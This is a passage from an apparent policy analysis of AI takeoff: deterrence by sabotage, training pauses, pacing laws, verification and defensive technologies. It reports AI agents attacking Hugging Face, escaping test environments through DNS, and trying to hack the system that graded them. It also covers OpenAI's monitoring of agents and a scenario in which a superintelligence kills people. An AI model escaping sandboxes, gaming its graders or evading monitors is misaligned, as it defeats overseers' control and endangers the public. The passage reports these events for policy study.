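| If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a plan can fail even when each step is more likely than not.

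Detection is the most obvious weakness. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not measure the company's acceleration precisely, and a foreign spy agency would have worse evidence for deciding whether to attack. Delaney expects American security to be too weak to keep China out. But Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might not believe even good intelligence.

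Sabotage is hard to time at any takeoff speed. In a very fast takeoff, a rival may notice too late. In a slow one, the leader can add computing power gradually without ever crossing an obvious line, and the rival may prefer to catch up by stealing the models. Delaney thinks sabotage fits best with a takeoff lasting between months and years. Vague limits can still deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would get an aircraft shot down.

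In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz doubts that limited sabotage would achieve much. He grants that it might delay a project by some months but questions how useful the delay would be, and he expects sabotage to become harder as AI takes over more of the work and checks it for errors. A state that wanted a longer delay would have to use more force, and Mowshowitz thinks missile strikes on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war.

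This is a serious problem for a policy meant to prevent war. Nuclear deterrence requires states to respond to an unmistakable event, a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM requires them to attack a nuclear-armed country over a forecast. The early steps are more believable, because states already hack one another, but they are also the least likely to stop a determined government. MAIM could still work as a warning that brings both sides to negotiate, if each is also willing to limit its own AI. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence, similarly proposes that countries deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of a deal.

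### RAND's 2026 strategies

RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy in the Cold War, published several analyses of these dangers in 2026. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that it is dangerous to believe the first country to reach AGI will win permanently. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare to counter new weapons that rivals develop with AI, rather than race or restrict AI. Rivals would then gain less by attacking, and the United States would have less to fear from coming second.

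RAND's broadest plan is *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarises it. RAND compares seven possible strategies:

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
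| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and the ability to recover from incidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above certain thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced AI and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Let markets and competition produce safety |

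RAND does not choose among them because the best choice depends on how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with superintelligence, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes. It instead recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now to keep as many options open as possible. The United States would learn to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements, modernise its security agencies and write emergency plans.

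Keeping options open is sensible when nobody can predict takeoff speed, but some options are available only for a limited time. A moratorium needs inspectors and agreed methods before anyone reaches the threshold. RAND's version of deterrence would be much harder to carry out than MAIM's early steps, since destroying a Chinese AI programme would mean attacking a nuclear power. If superintelligence could arrive by 2028, a government that waited for more evidence before choosing might be left with only acceleration and emergency measures.

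Existing arms control offers little to build on. Perry World House notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the May conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. It sees more promise in agreements about AI and nuclear weapons, partly because it expects armed forces to adopt AI over years rather than months. Governments have mostly disavowed letting an algorithm decide to launch nuclear weapons, but have made no formal commitment. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means.

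## Can the takeoff be slowed?

AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, but only by weeks. OpenAI twice stopped some training after its agents broke out of their test environments. Anthropic delayed training its next model, which forecasters think will hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. A much longer slowdown would need laws, and probably an agreement between the United States and China that each side could verify.

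### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and shut them down. Later that month it paused some training for two weeks, which it announced on 18 August. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI said it paused because monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing stronger models (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

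OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (刘, 2026). Some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also built a monitoring system that was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. If a company monitored all its research this way for a year, the monitoring would use about two months' worth of its computing, so routine monitoring could slow a company more than a two-week pause does.

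The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a public chatbot through DNS, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested the system. According to the company's own account in November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, this second pause ended on 1 October.

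Some readers of the August announcement suspected it was marketing or an excuse for a disappointing training run, and 刘 notes that outsiders can hardly tell the difference. The September pause is harder to dismiss because OpenAI had to admit that its improved controls had not worked.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

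As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use the model during that time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved.

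The AI Futures Project has estimated what such measures achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
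| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The figures come from the group's simulations of AI progress, and those for the longer wait are the middle of a wide range of results. For the training delay, the key assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff keep finding better methods, so a run that starts in January would use better ones than a run that starts in November. The company does lose six weeks of the new model's help with research. For example, if that help would have made progress 5–7% faster, a 42-day delay would set progress back by two or three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

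A waiting period slows the takeoff more because it delays the feedback loop with every new model. The figures for the 60–90-day wait are generous, though, because they are based on the assumption that the wait covers even small improvements.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true for product releases, but if the simulations are right, the pause shortens Anthropic's research lead by only a few days, so it is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause.

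### A legal speed limit

In September, Amodei (2026) had argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

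The essay proposes three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, similar to what bank supervisors sometimes get. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help to do this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The heads of several leading AI companies backed the plan within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to Parekh. Support also came from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, who signed a letter that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

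*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and accept embedded evaluators, and the government could block dangerous models. The most novel part would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable, and a government agency could extend the wait.

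With a waiting period, lawmakers wouldn't have to decide exactly when AI research becomes too automated. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, which is harmless enough, while an AI that builds its own successor without people would be dangerous. Most work falls somewhere in between. But a waiting period would still require the law to define "significantly" more capable. Ten improvements of 5% each compound to 63%, so a company that introduced them one at a time might never trigger the wait.

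The law might also come too late. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that an American law of this kind takes four to six years to become an enforceable rule, because Congress must fund an agency, which must then hire staff and consult on regulations. Congress could save some of that time by writing the length of the wait into the law itself. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, which would help if federal ones were slow. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both want AI companies to stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

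### Limiting pretraining

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He would compare models by their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's progress on this measure had recently become about seven times as fast.

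A cap on pretraining would still let models improve in other ways. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that did about equally well on pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

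Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much such a cap would slow progress. Among open models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Companies could also disagree about the measurement. Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, so they look closer to any given limit, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable.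 Auditors would catch that trick easily but might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support a cap as a first standard that companies could improve.

### The case for years instead of weeks

Amodei believes the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", and considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replies that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown required, so China would probably have to slow down too.

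Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. It would then negotiate one of two agreements. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040*, would control the pace of AI development internationally. Plan S would stop work towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely. If the talks failed because China's leaders were determined to race, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing the race while trying to slow China down.

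In his September essay, Amodei hopes for a slowdown of an extra year or two, but in his November essay he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even a one-year slowdown by the United States alone could therefore use up the whole lead, unless slower American progress also slowed China or tighter export controls held it back. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how many years alignment needs, which neither can measure.

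### What would inspectors have to check?

An agreement between the United States and China would have to work without much trust. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it.

Training a leading AI model is harder to hide than a biology laboratory because it takes so many chips. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's 2025 disclosure law. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second. A secret run with 100,000 of them would cross the limit in about a month, one with 10,000 in nine and a half months, and one with 1,000 in about eight years. Ten thousand of these chips need about 14 megawatts, enough to power a small town.

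Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all large groups of chips. They could track new chips from the few factories that make the most advanced ones, register data centres and look for unexplained power use. Chips sold or smuggled before the agreement would be harder to find.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because a model spends much of that training producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use without seeing trade secrets or private conversations.

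Better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing power less effective. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a secret training run that first took 10,000 chips would take about 370 after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into algorithms. Such research needs far fewer people and machines than a large training run, so inspectors would have to rely more on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

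Embedded evaluators could provide some of the necessary experience. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has started working with them. But China is very unlikely to accept evaluators chosen by American companies, and the United States would have the same doubts about Chinese ones. By December, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments could use it to warn each other about accidents, but not to check whether anyone is training a forbidden model.

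### Rivals and benefits

The usual objection to slowing down is that careful companies would lose ground to careless ones. How much ground they would lose depends on how much their rivals' progress relies on their work. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and halves its pace for a year. If Chinese progress is independent of American work, the lead shrinks to three months. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying American work, that half slows down too, and the lead shrinks only to six months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

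Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people often hold back valuable technologies, although some assume this is impossible with AI. No country has pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies on any scale, even though no worldwide treaty forbids them and some countries might have gained an advantage. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace also thinks people wrongly dismiss temporary delays as worthless.

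These examples show that restraint is possible, but AI is a harder case. No government expected human cloning to determine the outcome of a war within a few years, and no company had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment for it.

Delay also means more deaths if AI would have cured diseases sooner. Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. How many more people die depends on what is delayed. A limit on training new models would still let doctors and scientists use existing ones, which many of them have barely begun to do. One of Grace's own examples shows the harm that excessive caution can do. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a good vaccine, but a law that slows AI should at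 least require legislators to review it by a set date.

### Does a pause build up an overhang?

A pause might only store up progress for later. Larsen and colleagues describe how this can happen with different kinds of limit. If companies stop training larger models but keep looking for better algorithms, they accumulate unused methods. If they have to move computing power from research to customers, they can move it back when the limit ends. If they have to wait before using a new model for research, they have a more capable model ready when the wait ends.

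Suppose AI normally advances one step a month, and a pause stops all new models for a year while researchers save up six steps' worth of unused improvements. When the pause ends, AI jumps six steps in a single release, which is half a year of normal progress. People have still had a full year without a stronger model, and AI is six months behind where it would have been. A thief who stole the unused methods during the pause could make the same jump earlier.

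Larsen and colleagues therefore think an overhang makes a pause a mistake only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they allowed two steps a month after the pause in this example, the overhang would last six months instead of disappearing overnight. They would need inspectors to enforce that pace, so ending a pause gradually requires much the same institutions as the pause itself.

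### Starting earlier to stretch the takeoff

Fear of an overhang once led to the opposite proposal. In 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that short timelines with a slow takeoff were probably the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning. If companies used chips and money as they became available, no large unused stock would have built up by the time AI became powerful, so progress would be smoother. People would have less time before takeoff but more time during it, when safety research and regulation would achieve more.

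One reader of that essay guessed that a pause gains six months at the current level of AI but loses three months at a more advanced level. On those numbers, the pause is a mistake if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. Another reader thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten beforehand. A third objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so starting early might make the dangerous period come sooner without making it longer. What happened in 2026 fits that objection, since software research sped up within months even though companies had been buying chips as fast as they could.

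The proposal's reasoning now mostly undercuts its original conclusion. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so the valuable months during takeoff appear to have begun, and accelerating would use them up faster. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, whereas current models provide plenty of useful evidence. The hope that an early start would keep the leaders few and Western has also faded, now that the best open model is Chinese.

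If Anthropic's pause on new releases lasted a long time, it could widen the gap between what AI can do and what the public has seen. Outside evaluators would then matter more, because ordinary users would no longer discover the new models' faults.

### Using the time

A delay helps only if people use it to do something they could not have done otherwise. OpenAI used its first pause to improve its monitoring, but an agent still escaped in September through a gap the company had missed. The six weeks Anthropic set aside may be worth more than the two or three days in the simulation if the company fixes its security before it has a more valuable model to protect.

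Different delays are long enough for different jobs. The estimates below assume that people start at once and mostly agree on what to do.

| Length of delay | What people could finish | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Repairs to known security problems and new tests of monitoring | Any new law |
| Two to three months | Independent testing of a new model before it joins AI research | Reliable tests for much stronger models |
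| One to two years | A federal law, a first team of inspectors and substantial alignment research on current models | Probably a treaty with working inspections |
| Ten years | A treaty, a register of chips and several corrections to both | Possibly a solution to alignment |

Whoever imposes a delay also has to decide what ends it. A fixed date is easy to check, but it can arrive before the work is finished. A safety milestone ties the delay to results, as Pachocki wants, but someone has to judge whether a company has reached it. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risk is so weak, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

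A combination would be possible, with a minimum wait that only independent evaluators could end. For that to work in 2027, Congress would have to give someone the authority and staff. The new Congress first meets in January, when Anthropic's six-week delay could also end.

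## Can protective technologies be made to arrive first?

Slowing AI delays its help to both attackers and defenders. Governments and research funders could instead try to change the order of arrival, by speeding up protective technologies or holding back only the dangerous ones. AI can help design defences, but people still have to put them in place. By November 2026, open-source projects had published fixes for only about one in eight of the software flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

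### From Bostrom's proposal to defensive acceleration

Bostrom named this approach differential technological development in 2002. He wanted to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes Bostrom's examples. In biology, he favoured faster work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. He also wanted to speed up superintelligence because it might reduce other dangers, though Nielsen suspects that few people today would call it protective.

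In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators, who can change the relative timing of technologies that affect each other's risks. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. Some protective technologies modify the dangerous one, like the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. Others, such as seat belts, limit the harm without changing the dangerous technology. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less danger.

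Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularised a related idea, d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), in a late-2023 essay. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for technology. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that protection should not depend on giving central authorities more power, because the authority may itself become the danger. Air filters and secure software meet this condition because they protect their owners whoever is in charge.

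Critics replied that speeding up good technologies is not enough if superintelligence is only a few years away. Buterin, a leading advocate of speeding up defences, found this the most convincing objection and proposed two ways to hold back dangerous AI. The first is legal liability for the people who use, offer or develop it. The second, if liability proved too weak, is to let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One design would make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week.

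### Why the order can change even if bans fail

According to Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. Sandberg's history of bans gives this some support. Bans have worked best against technologies that need large, visible facilities or that few people want, and badly against anything small and easy to copy, such as the encryption software whose spread the American government tried to limit in the 1990s. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. Nielsen thinks partial bans are still useful, just as house locks are, even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

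The conjecture is about what people will eventually be able to do, so it leaves open the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. Some inventions are long delayed by a lack of investment, and funders can bring these forward. Solar panels became about 20% cheaper with every doubling of total shipments, so early buyers helped make later panels affordable.

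Protective projects need less agreement than bans. Suppose 50 laboratories could each build a harmful technology, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. By the same calculation, if 50 funders each have a 5% chance of recognising a good protective project, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will pay for it. But one funder can usually pay only for the invention, and installing it may require thousands of hospitals, software companies or building owners to agree.

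### Cybersecurity: early access and repairs

Project Glasswing, described earlier, is the clearest recent attempt to put defenders first. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that about 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview in early April and had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Outsiders can't tell how many the partners have fixed in their own products. Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source software it scans itself, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares with its critics' figures:

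| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to open-source projects | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the projects | 629 |

The count of 217 fixes given earlier, from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), includes only flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. The higher figure also includes repairs by projects that never answered Anthropic. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, the gap between findings and fixes is growing. By VulnCheck's measure, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November.

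Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Since October, open-source projects have been able to ask for unchecked reports, and Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 of them, which leaves the checking to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They found that 19 did not describe a vulnerability and the other six described minor ones. Cornelißen's own, much smaller scanning project checks every flaw before reporting it. Projects have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported, though it dealt with only 15 projects, which may have been unusually responsive.

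A software fix protects people only once it reaches the version they use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where developers have fixed a flaw in the main copy of their code but not in a released version. AI has made these gaps much easier to find, including for attackers. Customers can also be slow to install a fix. In 2017, hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose fix had been public for two months. Companies that maintain software for others can help. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such effort by the software company Red Hat, which opened its Lightwell Clearinghouse to all customers in October.

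### Machine-checked software

A more ambitious defence is to prove that software lacks certain kinds of flaw. In formal verification, somebody specifies exactly what a program must or must not do, and a proof shows that it complies for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them. Experts took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel, so few projects could do the same.

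AI has reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), too many for anyone to read. People don't have to read them, because a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so an AI's mistakes only waste time (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

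Claude's no-crash proofs are limited in scope, despite the number of libraries involved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 specified entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of one type of chip running Linux. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, but not that it does its job correctly. A login program that accepted every password could pass. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning how to get people to adopt the verified versions. It says larger programs will probably need other protections, at least at first.

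### Biosecurity: monitoring, masks, air and DNA orders

Pathogen monitoring gives people time to respond. If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected two weeks earlier will have infected about one-eleventh as many people by the time it is found. In 2025, the American wastewater monitoring system covered more than 40% of the population, but the White House proposed cutting its budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Most of this monitoring looks for known viruses. A new virus may be detected only if laboratories sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and is less common.

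Masks protect against almost any airborne pathogen, so governments can stockpile them before knowing which one will spread. In March 2020, the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. A stockpile of reusable rubber respirators could be smaller. They cost roughly $30 each, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Governments could buy them without waiting for new technology.

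Air treatment works without people changing their behaviour, but it has to be installed in many buildings. Filters remove particles, and ultraviolet lamps damage viruses and bacteria. The lamps have performed very well in test rooms but less well in everyday use. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested them in Australian aged-care homes and found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on their main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested about 12% fewer. Residents can still infect each other at close range or in untreated rooms.

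Screening DNA orders aims to stop attackers before they obtain the genetic material to make a pathogen. Companies that make DNA compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the industry's main screening group say they account for about 80% of the market, but that figure can overstate how much protection screening provides. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

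AI can also disguise a dangerous sequence. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. If each design had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who ordered 20 would have a 46% chance of getting at least one, but would set off about 19 alarms. Screening therefore works much better if companies share their alarms and somebody investigates them.

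Governments have not consistently put biological defence first. An American rule required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. It was taking effect in spring 2025 when President Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. That August, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although this technology had produced some of the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines.

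### AI tools for government

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for forecasting, making deals and advising officials before rapid progress begins, so that governments are already using the tools when they need them most. It also suggests removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

Forecasting tools could warn officials of dangers sooner. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best language model it had tested was less accurate than expert forecasters, but the trend suggested that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Accuracy is easier to measure on questions that are answered quickly than on unprecedented events such as a takeoff.

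AI can help people find common ground too. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2024 that British participants preferred an AI's summaries of their group's shared views to summaries written by human mediators 56% of the time. The participants were discussing domestic political questions, not negotiating over armies or secret AI programmes. AI could draft a treaty that suits both the United States and China, but each would still need a way to check that the other was complying.

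Evidence on whether AI improves government administration is mixed. In a British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot, 20,000 civil servants said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But when the business department evaluated the same tool in 2025, it found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Price was not much of an obstacle that year, since OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to American agencies for $1. But agencies still had to connect the tools to old records, train staff and decide who was responsible for mistakes.

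### Faster invention, slow installation

AI can speed up the design of air filters far more than it speeds up installing them in schools. This can reverse the order in which a weapon and its defence arrive. Suppose research on a defence is 20 years ahead of research on the weapon it protects against. The defence takes five years to install, while an attacker can use the weapon as soon as it exists. If AI shortens the research lead to less than five years but doesn't speed up installation, the weapon will be usable before the defence is in place.

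| Speed of research | Defence's research lead | Time to install the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 years | 5 years | Defence is ready 15 years early |
| 4 times normal | 5 years | 5 years | Both are ready together |
| 10 times normal | 2 years | 5 years | Defence is ready 3 years late |

Speeding up offensive and defensive research equally can help the attacker, because it shortens the defence's research lead but not the time needed to install the defence. The defence arrives in time only if its original research lead, divided by the speed-up, is longer than the extra time it takes to install.

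Some defences suit a fast takeoff better than others. The estimates below are rough and assume that governments start in December 2026 and have the money.

| Defence | Time to install widely | In place by mid-2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to software that updates automatically | Days to weeks | Yes, once somebody writes them |
| AI advice for senior officials | Weeks to months | Yes |
| DNA screening by the main suppliers | Months after a law passes | Probably |
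| Respirators for essential workers | One to three years | Partly |
| Replacements for insecure industrial equipment | Five years or more | No |
| Air treatment in most public buildings | A decade or more | No |

In a ten-year takeoff, all six protections could be in place before superintelligence, and robots might speed up work on the last two. In a takeoff of a few months, people would depend mostly on software and whatever they had bought beforehand. Stockpiling and construction are therefore most valuable if they begin before anyone knows how fast the takeoff will be.

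### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030 by releasing a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly and then triggering them with a chemical. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the attacker gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the same scenario allows for cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

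Buterin estimates that several measures together could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Better air might reduce transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring even measles to the point where it stops spreading.

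The result depends heavily on coverage. Suppose each measure reaches only half of the transmission it is meant to prevent. Better air then cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, because half of it continues as before. The factors for testing and immune defences fall to 1.5 and 1.2, so the combined reduction falls from a factor of 18 to about 2.9. That might be just enough to contain the original strain of Covid-19, but not measles. Buterin's argument therefore depends as much on how widely the measures are installed as on how well they work.

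Buterin accepts that many of these measures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, and says the argument gets stronger as timelines get longer. The argument also holds only if Consensus-1 does not control all local security forces, cannot hack every defence at once and does not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin thinks people can meet these conditions by keeping security local, verifying important code and giving individuals AI that works only for them.

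The *AI 2027* scenario is written to break some of these conditions. The American and Chinese AIs jointly design their replacement, Consensus-1, so the second-strongest AI is no longer available to help defenders. In reality, a rival AI might exist but be too far behind to help. If AI progress became ten times as fast, even the best open model's three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Buterin agrees that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor is very far ahead, so he considers it risky to concentrate the best AI in a single company or country.

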